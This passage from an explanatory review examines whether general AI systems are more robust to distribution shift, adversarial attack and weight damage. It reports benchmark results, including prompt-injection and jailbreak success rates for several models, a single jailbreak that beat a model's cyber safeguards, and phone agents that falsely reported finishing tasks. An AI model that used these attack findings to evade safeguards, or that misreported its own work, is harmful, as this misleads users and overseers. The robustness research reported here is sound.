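| Training on the Flickr images | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy under the shifts |
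|---|---|---|
| With captions, like CLIP | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Images first, then category labels | 35.7% | 18.8% |

Both models kept about 53% of their ImageNet accuracy. Fang and colleagues also tried more than a hundred ways of wording CLIP's labels. Some raised CLIP's effective robustness, but only by making it less accurate, and mixing in random guesses would have had the same effect. Networks trained with CLIP-like matching methods on ImageNet alone gained little or no effective robustness. That left the variety of the training images as the remaining cause.

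This result fits poorly with the hypothesis. The second Flickr model's last stage of training was a narrow task, sorting pictures into 953 categories, yet it was about as robust as the model that could accept any label. A wide range of images seems to have been enough without a wide range of tasks. But the first stage of its training was broad in another sense, because the model had to learn to represent 15 million images with no particular use specified.

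Test pictures copied into CLIP's training data can't explain much of its advantage. Radford and colleagues searched for duplicates in 35 test collections and found a median overlap of 2.2%. The largest effect they detected on accuracy was 0.6 points, on a collection of bird photographs. ObjectNet had no overlap, because its makers released it after OpenAI had gathered CLIP's data. However, the researchers couldn't check how many duplicates their search had missed.

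A subtler kind of overlap is harder to rule out. CLIP may never have trained on a particular test sketch, but its huge collection of web images probably contains plenty of sketches. Radford and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP does little about the underlying brittleness of neural networks and instead relies on training data so varied that hardly anything is unfamiliar. Their example of an exception is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. CLIP's training data held almost no similar images, and CLIP read only 88% of the digits correctly. A very simple classifier that works directly on the pixels did better. That classifier had trained on MNIST, so the two systems weren't tested under the same shift, but the result does show how poorly CLIP performs when its training data has a gap.

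CLIP's advantage also depends on the kind of change. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP generally fails to beat comparable standard models except under natural shifts. More specialised training can also reduce the advantage. When Radford and colleagues fitted a classifier to CLIP's internal features with 16 labelled examples per category, the classifier matched the original CLIP on ImageNet but was less robust on other datasets.

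The question remains open for the vision-language models that came after CLIP and can discuss an image as well as label it. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) warns that models with strong scores on everyday photographs may do much worse on medical images, charts or screenshots, and that few benchmarks systematically vary the wording of questions. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested models on difficult natural images in three kinds of task and found that versions of CLIP with extra training for robustness did worse than plain CLIP in most cases.

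### Agents with altered instructions and tools

Language models now work as agents, using software tools over many steps, so conditions can change in more ways. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) altered one of four things that an agent relies on: the user's request, the written procedures for the task, information carried over from earlier, or the descriptions of the tools. Each alteration removed necessary information, added irrelevant information or inserted false information, giving 12 kinds of perturbation. If essential information was missing, the agent could still succeed by asking for it.

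They tested ten models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents consists of professional work in banking, consulting and law, and Toolathlon of long tasks across several software applications. The table shows each model's normal score, its average score under the perturbations and, in brackets, the share it lost. The capability index comes from the company Artificial Analysis.

| Model | Capability index | APEX-Agents | Toolathlon |
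|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 81.0 → 68.2 (16%) | 32.0 → 28.3 (12%) |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 61 | 85.5 → 80.6 (6%) | 34.0 → 29.7 (13%) |
| Kimi-K3 | 60 | 40.0 → 39.0 (3%) | 32.0 → 23.0 (28%) |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 58 | 64.0 → 36.4 (43%) | 12.0 → 7.1 (41%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 84.0 → 80.3 (4%) | 32.0 → 24.1 (25%) |
| GLM-5.2 | 53 | 72.0 → 52.3 (27%) | 16.0 → 7.1 (56%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52 | 88.0 → 47.0 (47%) | 28.0 → 21.4 (24%) |
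| Kimi-K2.6 | 45 | 68.0 → 58.4 (14%) | 24.0 → 16.4 (32%) |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 42 | 64.0 → 54.1 (16%) | 16.0 → 8.3 (48%) |
| GLM-5.1 | 41 | 56.0 → 33.3 (41%) | 24.0 → 18.7 (22%) |

Every model lost some performance on both benchmarks. The three most capable models lost less than half as much, on average, as the other seven. But the link between capability and robustness was weak, and with only ten models it could easily be due to chance. The two DeepSeek models are one point apart on the capability index, yet one lost over ten times as large a share of its performance as the other on APEX-Agents. The models' robustness rankings on the two benchmarks were also almost unrelated, which would be surprising if models had a general capacity to withstand change.

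Some of the scatter may be luck. On APEX-Agents, the model with the highest normal score lost the largest share of it, and the model with the lowest lost the smallest share. Luck could produce this pattern because each normal score comes from a single attempt at 25 tasks, and a lucky run would exaggerate a model's loss while an unlucky one would understate it.

Xu and colleagues also read 30 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded under normal conditions but failed after a perturbation. The agent did not mention a possible problem in 27 of them, and it did not suggest in any of the 30 that someone had altered its instructions, information or tools. The most common mistake was to accept a false value and carry it through to the final answer. Unlike the agents in Richens and Everitt's theorem, the agents in this study had to detect each change themselves.

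Small, plausible changes could also do more harm than obvious ones. For Hunyuan-3-High, a false description of a tool lowered success by 21 points, while removing a tool lowered it by about 5. A tool with a false description still runs without an error message, so the problem is harder to notice than a missing tool.

### What happens when a broad model specialises

All ten of those models are broad, so AgentPerturb can't show how a narrow one would have done. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) took a general-purpose model with 7 billion weights, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and trained it for one narrow job, answering questions about places in Beijing with 12 tools that look up things such as telephone numbers, distances and ticket prices. One version learned by imitating 6,050 worked examples, and another learned by trial and error. The researchers compared both with the original model, which has the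 same size and design.

The table gives accuracy, with the share of normal accuracy that each version kept in brackets:

| Change | Original model | Trained on examples | Trained by trial and error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3% | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| Vaguer or more colloquial request | 20.9% (71%) | 78.3% (95%) | 74.8% (82%) |
| Irrelevant details in the request | 14.0% (48%) | 75.2% (91%) | 61.0% (67%) |
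| Random name for the ticket-price tool | 21.6% (74%) | 66.8% (81%) | 79.2% (87%) |
| New description forbids the tool's usual use | 20.6% (70%) | 40.8% (50%) | 64.3% (70%) |

The narrow versions were more accurate in every row, and in most rows they also kept a larger share of their accuracy. Specialising had made them skilled enough to cope with muddled requests. The original model did no better than the trial-and-error version even in the last row, where a familiar tool no longer did its usual job.

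The example-trained version did badly there and even worse in some other tests. In one, a tool returned a notice that it was obsolete, with the name of its replacement. The original model lost 8.5% of its accuracy and the example-trained version lost 45.3%, often because it carried on as if the first tool had worked. In another, an essential tool failed and had no alternative, so the correct response was that the task was impossible. The original model gave that response in 12.2% of cases and the example-trained version in 0.2%. The version trained by trial and error usually detected the failure but tended to make up an answer anyway, because its training had rewarded correct answers and included no impossible tasks.

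Lv and colleagues repaired most of this by disturbing 30% of the training examples. The loss from a forbidden tool fell from 50.4% to 4.1%, and correct refusals rose from 0.2% to 99.6%. Each kind of disturbance mainly fixed the matching problem. Training with strange replies from tools cut the loss in the obsolete-tool test to 3.2% but left correct refusals at 1.7%. Training with impossible tasks raised correct refusals to 99.2% but left a loss of 36.5% in the obsolete-tool test. Much as with CLIP, variety in training helped here when it was of the relevant kind.

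Training on many tasks at once doesn't necessarily avoid these problems. Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRM*, compared agents in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. Two of them, AgentGym and Agent-FLAN, had trained on a range of agent tasks that included ALFWorld. The researchers then changed the list of available actions in the instructions, in five different ways:

| Agent | Normal success | Average over the five changes | Worst change |
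|---|---|---|---|
| AgentGym | 61.9% | 31.2% | 5.9% |
| Agent-FLAN | 67.2% | 30.9% | 1.5% |
| AgentRefine, not trained on ALFWorld | 44.8% | 49.3% | 44.8% |
| General model with a separate judge | 54.5% | 52.0% | 48.5% |

The last agent was a general-purpose model with no extra training on agent tasks. It made five attempts at each chore, and a second model, trained partly on ALFWorld, picked the most promising one. Xia and colleagues suspect that AgentGym and Agent-FLAN had memorised which actions tend to follow which instructions. If so, their broad training had given them only a collection of separate, brittle skills. AgentRefine had the lowest score under normal conditions, but its average score did not fall when conditions changed, which fits the idea that practice on the exact task had made the other two fragile.

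### Changed screens and changed rooms

Tests of phone-operating agents separate the effect of scale more cleanly. In each of the 116 tasks in Liu, Da and colleagues' *AndroidReality* (2026), the researchers changed the screen's appearance, interrupted the agent with something like an advertisement or a permission request, or delayed or dropped its taps. They tested eight agents that specialise in operating screens. Six of these belong to two families called GUI-Owl:

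| Agent | Billions of weights | Normal success | Success after changes | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl | 7 | 63.8% | 48.3% | 24% |
| GUI-Owl | 32 | 64.7% | 41.8% | 35% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5 | 2 | 48.7% | 26.3% | 46% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5 | 4 | 43.1% | 29.7% | 31% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5 | 8 | 56.9% | 37.1% | 35% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5 | 32 | 67.7% | 43.1% | 36% |

Size improved these agents' skill more reliably than their robustness. In the older family, the larger agent started level with the smaller one but scored well below it after the changes. In the newer family, the largest agent still scored highest after the changes because it had started from a higher score. However, it lost the most points, and it lost a larger share of its score than the agents with 4 and 8 billion weights.

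When a new layout moved a button, agents of every size kept tapping its usual place, sometimes dozens of times. Some closed an advertisement and reported that they had finished the task. Liu and colleagues had one agent check its progress before each step, and its failures fell from 60 to 50 under changed conditions and from 44 to 35 under unchanged ones. The agent had no further training, so it already had some of the ability it needed to recover but hadn't been using it.

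Robots show similar weaknesses. Many general-purpose robot policies are *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers usually train them on data from many robots and tasks, then on the specific tasks the robot will perform. These policies often succeed more than 90% of the time on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), modest changes to conditions such as the camera's position or the robot's starting posture cut success from 95% to below 30%. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) changed the objects, their starting positions, the instructions and the surroundings, and success fell from over 90% to zero.

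*LIBERO-Plus* found that rewording the instructions made little difference, but further tests indicated that this was because the policies were largely ignoring the instructions, not because they were robust. *LIBERO-PRO* found that policies kept making the same grasping movements after researchers replaced the target with an irrelevant object. The final round of training on LIBERO may have overridden what the policies had learned from earlier, broader training. To find out whether that earlier training helped at all, researchers would have to test policies without it under the same changes. The closest existing comparison is still the robot-hand experiment by Akkaya and colleagues, which favoured the more broadly trained policy.

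### Does intended behaviour carry over?

An agent can keep its skills in new conditions and still stop doing what its developers intended, as the CoinRun agent did. Breadth matters here too, because a general-purpose model will encounter far more situations than its developers can include in its *alignment training*, the part of training that shapes what it aims to do and refuses to do.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports Anthropic's comparison of several kinds of alignment training on older Claude models. One test put the model in fictional dilemmas where it could misbehave. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the model's score on it, but not its behaviour in separate audits. Training the model to advise other people on their ethical dilemmas reduced its misbehaviour in the test to almost nothing, even though giving advice is quite different from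 facing temptation. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems behaving well.

The failure of the test-like cases resembles that of AgentGym and Agent-FLAN, which did well on ALFWorld until someone changed the list of actions. Lessons about reasons and principles may carry over better because they apply to more situations. But the experiment compares kinds of training rather than broad and narrow models, so it doesn't show that a more general model would keep its intended behaviour more reliably.

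In an *Interpretability team priorities update* from December 2026, Anthropic's Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If so, a model that can do more kinds of work may also face more situations that its alignment training doesn't carry over to.

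## Are general systems harder to defeat with deliberate attacks?

In most tests of changed conditions, researchers choose the changes without knowing what a particular system finds hardest. An attacker looks for exactly that. Ordinary tests therefore measure how a system does in typical cases, while attacks measure its *worst-case robustness*, the performance it keeps under the most harmful change that someone can find. For an input x and a set of permitted changes δ:

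typical error = average over δ of error(x + δ)

worst-case error = maximum over δ of error(x + δ)

A system's average performance can improve greatly while its worst-case performance stays the same. Suppose a system fails on one input in 1,000, and better training reduces this to one in 100,000. Ordinary users will see a hundredth as many failures. But an attacker who can try a million inputs should still find about ten, and may need only one. The attacker does have to search longer, so researchers often report how much computing power an attack takes as well as how often it works.

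### Superhuman programs and weak opponents

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested whether skill far above human level prevents such failures. They attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself and searches through possible continuations before each move. The researchers trained new networks, called adversaries, by having them play a fixed copy of KataGo many times.

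The first adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. Training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After the researchers added a rule against early passing, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

A second adversary, trained with about 14% of KataGo's computing power, found a different weakness. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. Even without the rule about passing, KataGo usually lost:

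| KataGo's search steps per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it uses 4,096 search steps. Yet in the games it lost to the adversary, it typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, sometimes until one move before it lost the ring. The adversary plays Go badly and loses to amateurs, so it wins only by exploiting a weakness in KataGo.

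KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with such rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. In one, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program:

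| Defence | Search steps | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice with rings, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Practice with rings, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, against the last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, against a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The adversary that won 91% of games used a new trick that didn't involve rings, and the others used variations on the ring. The defences made attacks harder. For example, the adversary in the fourth row, which won 81% of games, won only 4% when the defended program used 4,096 search steps. The defended programs also did well against the adversaries they had trained against, but they didn't learn to recognise rings in general, although the variations look minor to people.

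These results show that great skill at a task doesn't guarantee worst-case robustness, even in Go, where robustness should be easier to achieve. Tseng and colleagues point out that an attacker in Go can only make legal moves, and that KataGo trained by playing against an opponent that was trying to win. They conclude that robustness will probably be even harder to achieve in more open-ended tasks.

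The results can't show whether generality helps, because KataGo plays only Go. They may weakly support the hypothesis, since amateurs are much more general than KataGo and can easily learn to deal with the rings. But people differ from KataGo in so many other ways that their success isn't good evidence that generality helps. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's training was too uniform, since its only opponent had the same strength and reasoned the same way. A system with broader experience might already have a concept of a closed loop that it could apply to Go.

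### Size and smoothness

There is also a mathematical reason to expect a network that is too small to be easy to attack. A function's *Lipschitz constant* is the fastest rate at which its output can change as its input changes. If the constant is 2, changing the input by 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.2. A network with a small constant is smooth, so an attacker has to change the input more to get a different answer.

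Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider a network with p weights that learns from n examples, each with d input numbers. The labels contain some random noise, and the network fits them so closely that it must have fitted part of the noise. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they prove that:

Lipschitz constant ≥ (ε / σ) × √(nd / p)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, and ε is how far the network's average squared error on the training examples falls below σ². With 10,000 examples of 100 input numbers each, about 10,000 weights should be enough just to fit the examples, but √(nd / p) is then 10. The network needs a million weights, or n times d, to bring it down to 1.

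The proof relies on the fact that, in many high-dimensional datasets, a smooth function gives almost the same output for nearly all inputs. Such a function is therefore unlikely to match many noisy labels. For n labels, d-dimensional inputs and a function with Lipschitz constant L, the chance of a match is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p weights can produce roughly e^p meaningfully different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L². This means L must be at least about √(nd/p).

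The result sets only a minimum steepness, so a large network can still be much steeper than that. With a million weights, the network in the example could have a Lipschitz constant of about 1 or of 1,000. Bubeck and Sellke show how to construct a smooth function with about nd weights by placing a gentle bump around each example, but they don't prove that ordinary training finds such a function.

They also estimated roughly that a robust ImageNet classifier might need 10 to 100 billion weights, while the networks people had trained for robustness had 100 million to a billion. They called this estimate highly speculative, partly because nobody knows how many dimensions photographs effectively have. If their assumption about the data doesn't hold, far fewer weights might be enough. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) argues that a number proportional to n, rather than nd, may be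 enough for some kinds of data.

The formula also suggests that breadth could make a network of fixed size less smooth. If the network has to fit twice as many noisy examples equally closely, its minimum steepness rises by about 41%. A broader system may therefore need to be larger to stay as smooth as a narrow one.

### Larger models and training against attacks

Larger size didn't reliably protect the single-task classifiers that Howe and colleagues tested. On film reviews, an attack's success rate fell from almost 100% against the smallest Pythia model to less than 20% against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to attack than one with 124 million.

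*Adversarial training*, in which developers attack a model and then train it on the attacked examples, had a much more reliable effect. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds, although each round took more computing power.

Training against one attack also helped protect larger models from a slightly different one. Howe and colleagues trained models against hostile text at the end of a message, then tested them with the text elsewhere. When the text was 90% of the way through the message, the larger models kept most of their protection, while the smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When it was at the beginning, no model was reliably protected. So capability may make training against attacks more useful without replacing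 it.

Attackers can also use more computing power. At every model size that Howe and colleagues studied, doubling it for both sides favoured the attacker. But attacks required relatively more computing power as the models grew, and if this continues, defenders of very large models could eventually have the advantage.

The outlook is worse for image classifiers. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) varied the size of the network and the amount and quality of the data used for adversarial training. The images came from CIFAR-10, which the best ordinary classifiers label almost perfectly. The attacker could change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. The best network, trained on 300 million artificial images, classified 74% of the attacked images correctly, 3 percentage points more than the previous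 record.

From these trends, the researchers predicted that accuracy would level off at about 90%. People also scored about 90%, because some attacks had changed a picture so much that its original label no longer fitted. The researchers estimated that existing methods would need about 10³⁰ calculations to match people, roughly a billion times as many as their best network had used. They concluded that progress would require better methods, not just more computing power.

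### More time to reason

Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can let them reason for longer without retraining them. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested how longer reasoning affected attacks on two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini. In some tests, the models had to solve arithmetic problems while an attacker tried to make them give a particular wrong answer. In others, a web page contained hidden, misleading instructions.

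As the models reasoned for longer, attacks generally succeeded less often, and in many cases the success rate approached zero. The models hadn't been trained against these attacks or given information about them. Longer reasoning also helps with ordinary problems, so this is some of the better evidence that a general ability can improve worst-case robustness. But the experiments compare each model with itself at different amounts of reasoning, so they don't show how being able to do more kinds of task affects robustness.

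Longer reasoning didn't help reliably when the rules were ambiguous. For requests that might be harmful, attackers could sometimes find a wording that didn't clearly break the rules, and more reasoning didn't prevent this. Zaremba and colleagues explain that reasoning can help a model apply rules to unfamiliar cases only if the model has learned the rules and can distinguish instructions from other text.

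*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in smaller, openly available models. When the limit on reasoning was raised from 100 to 16,000 tokens (words or parts of words), one model, QwQ-32B, went from ignoring about 35% of planted instructions to about 75%. In contrast, Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of harmful requests however long it reasoned.

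If an attacker can read the reasoning, more of it can make matters worse. A model may write down a secret while working out that it shouldn't reveal it. If each token has a chance q of giving something away, the chance that a text of L tokens does so is:

1 − (1 − q)^L

If q is 0.01%, this probability is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Wu and colleagues also checked the model's reasoning for traces of planted instructions. For one model, the share of cases with no traces fell from about 90% to below 20% as the token limit rose. They caution that this isn't always a practical danger, because an attacker may need to change what the model does rather than what it writes while reasoning.

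*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust, and that model size doesn't explain the difference. It proposes that reasoning is more useful when the parts of an attacked input resemble the training data. If so, reasoning should help least against the most unfamiliar attacks.

### More ways in

A spam filter only sorts messages, so an attacker can do little more than get a message into the wrong folder. A general-purpose agent may read email, browse the web, look at images and make payments. Each kind of input gives an attacker another way in, and the attacker could misuse each of the agent's abilities.

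Suppose each kind of input has a 5% chance of containing a weakness that an attacker can find, independently of the others. A system with one kind of input has a 5% chance of being vulnerable, and a system with 20 kinds has a 64% chance. To lower its overall chance to 5%, the broader system would have to reduce the chance for each kind of input to about 0.26%. Real weaknesses often have common causes, which would make the difference smaller, but a general system still has to be more robust in each area to be equally safe overall.

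Claude Opus 4.6's resistance to planted instructions differed greatly between two test settings, according to Anthropic figures from February 2026 reported by VentureBeat. In a restricted coding environment, the attacks never succeeded, even after 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Additional safeguards reduced the second figure to 57.1%. The model also had extended reasoning turned on in the graphical tests, so the type of input may not account for the whole difference.

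Wu and colleagues point out that an agent using tools while it reasons may do something harmful before it answers, even if its reasoning is hidden. A check on the final answer would come too late to prevent the harm.

### Better models or better safeguards?

The newest models are more capable and harder to attack than their predecessors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to instructions planted in outside material rose from 96.23% to 99.79% in internal tests. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, gave attackers up to 15 attempts per scenario. It estimated that they would succeed in 8.5% of cases against Astra, compared with 27.0% against the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

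A system that is robust on average can still do poorly in the worst case. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

OpenAI mainly credits adversarial training for the improvement. An automated attacker searches for planted instructions that work, and the model learns to resist them. In a separate account of its preparations for Astra, OpenAI credits new training methods for making the model refuse more often in tests of *jailbreaks*, which are attempts to get a model to give harmful help it would otherwise refuse. In tests involving cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

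Astra also improved against attackers that OpenAI had kept out of training, including some that adapted to its replies over several messages. Greater general ability may have helped Astra apply its training to these new attacks, as greater size helped models in Howe and colleagues' experiments. But Astra also had more robustness training than earlier models, and OpenAI didn't separate the two effects.

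Safeguards outside the model further complicate the comparison. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on the model alone, but the version of Astra in Gray Swan's test had safeguards enabled. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes the model as the company's most robust so far on a benchmark that Gray Swan developed with the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes. However, Anthropic's tests of planted instructions include a safeguard that can pass a suspicious request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to answer, so the result applies to the whole system rather than to Claude Fable 5.1 alone.

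Without these safeguards, the results were mixed. Anthropic compared Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, with the less capable Claude Opus 5. Mythos 5.1 refused more of the malicious coding requests (90.3% against 83.6%), but fewer of the malicious tasks that involved operating a computer (85.7% against 93.75%). These were direct requests rather than attacks tailored to the model, but if the more capable model were generally more resistant to misuse, it should have refused more often in both tests.

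A single jailbreak can also defeat a model's safeguards across a whole subject. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI's experts found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber question OpenAI had supplied, including when the model was working as an agent over several turns.

Results from earlier models are another reason to doubt that general ability explains the recent gains. Zaremba and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Ren and colleagues that models trained with more computing power tended to do worse on jailbreak tests. Astra reversed that pattern, but by then OpenAI had greatly expanded its training against attacks.

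## Do more capable networks tolerate damage to their own parts?

A system can also fail because something changes inside it. Researchers usually test how well a network tolerates this by removing layers or single units, adding random noise to the weights (the closest thing a network has to genetic mutation), or storing the weights at lower precision, which is called *quantisation*. A 16-bit weight can take up to 65,536 values, while a 4-bit weight can take only 16. If those 16 values run evenly from −0.8 to 0.7, a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. Developers often round weights on purpose to save memory, so this kind of damage is common.

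Researchers usually measure harm to a language model by its *perplexity*. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so lower is better.

### Removing layers

Each layer of a transformer adds to a running total and passes it on. If a layer is deleted, the total goes straight to the next one. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in eight models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families, without retraining them. The altered models generally kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token.

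Deleting the first layer was catastrophic, probably because the other layers depend on it to turn tokens into a usable form. Swapping the last two layers did similar harm to the Pythia models but not to GPT-2. The middle layers mattered least, and swapping two of them did less harm than deleting one.

Models with more layers withstood the loss of a layer better, partly because each layer is a smaller share of the model. Deleting one layer removes about 8% of the layers in the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 12, but only 2% in the largest, which has 48. Lad and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 did better than Pythia partly because its layers contain fewer weights. GPT-2's developers had also used *dropout*, which trains a network to work with missing parts by switching off random units.

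It is fairer to remove the same share of each model. *PIP* (2025) describes a method for choosing which layers to remove, and reports these perplexities for three sizes of the language model OPT:

| Weights | Intact | 12.5% of layers removed | About 30% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 16.9 | 20.4 | 98.9 |
| 2.7 billion | 15.2 | 19.5 | 44.6 |
| 6.7 billion | 13.2 | 15.6 | 35.3 |

Size made little difference to the effect of light damage. Under heavy damage, the smallest model's perplexity rose almost sixfold, while the largest model's rose by a factor of 2.7. The difference may only reflect spare capacity, since a large model still has many weights after losing 30% of its layers. *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders* (2024) retrained models after removing layers and found that the final loss depended more on the number of weights left than on the share of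 layers kept.

The effect of removing layers can depend greatly on which ones are removed. In *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026), removing four randomly chosen layers from a Mistral model gave a perplexity between 8.7 and 134.7 over three tries. Removing the last four layers gave 62 for Mistral and 2,467 for a Qwen model.

### Later layers that compensate

Some of this tolerance comes from later parts of the network changing what they do. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a model with 7 billion weights on 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport a named athlete plays. They disabled the attention layers, which bring in information from earlier words, one at a time by replacing each layer's output with its output on an unrelated prompt. When they disabled a middle layer, later layers made up for about 70% of the drop in the leading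 answer's score.

Part of the recovery came from another attention layer that contributed more than usual. The rest came from later layers that normally lower the leading answer's score but lowered it less once it had fallen. The model's developers hadn't used dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training, so they hadn't deliberately trained it to cope with such damage. McGrath and colleagues suggest that ordinary training may occasionally break parts of a network and so favour backups, but they call this conjecture.

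Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found compensation for the loss of single attention heads, the smaller units that make up an attention layer, in models of several sizes and families. They measured it as:

self-repair = change in the correct answer's score − change in the head's direct contribution

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the score, but disabling it lowers the score by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the network has made up 60% of the loss. For real heads, compensation varied greatly from one prompt to the next, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

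Perhaps 30% of the repair came from a routine step that scales the network's internal signal to a standard size. Disabling a head tends to shrink the signal, so this step divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. This part of the repair is a side effect of the scaling and doesn't require the network to have learned a backup.

Neighbouring layers also partly cancel each other in undamaged models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found this in five of seven model families. In one model it was absent after 5% of training and had appeared by 21%. A layer cancels less when the layer before it contributes less, which may soften the effect of deleting a layer. But GPT-2 models don't show this cancellation, and they were the more robust family in Lad and colleagues' tests, so cancellation can't be the main reason networks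 survive losing a layer.

### Parts a network can't lose

A network that survives the loss of a whole layer may still depend on a single weight. Yu, Wang and colleagues set one weight in Llama-7B to zero in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024). The model's average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70% to 35%, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.7 to 1,211. When they removed 7,000 of the model's other largest weights, average accuracy was still 69%.

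This *super weight* creates a very large internal signal that persists through all the later layers. Among other effects, the signal makes common words less probable relative to meaningful ones. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81%. Without the super weight, the most likely next word was "the", at 9%.

Larger models have super weights too. Yu and colleagues list one for Llama-7B, two for Llama-13B and three for Llama-30B. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) removed the listed weights from two OLMo models. Perplexity rose about 3,700-fold in the model with 1 billion weights and 4,400-fold in the one with 7 billion.

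Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the problem isn't universal, because they saw no effect in five other models. But they chose which weights to remove there by size alone, whereas Yu's team had traced the unusual signal back to its source. Subramanian's team may therefore have missed super weights in the five models.

Models of the same size can differ sharply in how well they tolerate damage. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B with LLaDA-8B, which fills in a text over several passes instead of writing it word by word. Removing the strongest channel of the internal signal made LLaDA repeat itself, while Llama lost only a little accuracy on mathematics problems. Further training may not remove such weak points. According to *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025), disabling the same handful of neurons still crippled models after fine-tuning and reinforcement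 learning.

Changes to a model's weights show a similar contrast between typical and worst cases. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that larger models could absorb more random noise in their weights before their benchmark scores collapsed. But when they changed the weights in the most harmful direction they could find, even the smallest step they tried ruined the model, whatever its size. The tolerance of random noise also depends on the measure. Benchmark scores, which count answers as right or wrong, hardly moved until the collapse. On a measure based on the models' probabilities, performance declined smoothly, so a model may lose confidence well before it starts giving wrong answers.

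*Neural Thickets* (2026) reports that random changes to a large model's weights often make it better at some task, which rarely happens with small models. Its explanation is that large models are surrounded by slightly different versions of themselves that specialise in particular tasks. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains. They also got similar or larger gains on most reasoning tasks by adding a random bias to the model's output scores instead of changing its weights, so the gains don't require these specialised versions.

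### Longer training

Training a model on more text normally makes it more capable but can also make it more fragile. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained small models on between 4 and 128 billion tokens, then added the same amount of noise to each model's weights. The longer a model had trained, the more its perplexity rose. With enough noise, the models trained on the most text ended up worse than those trained on less text.

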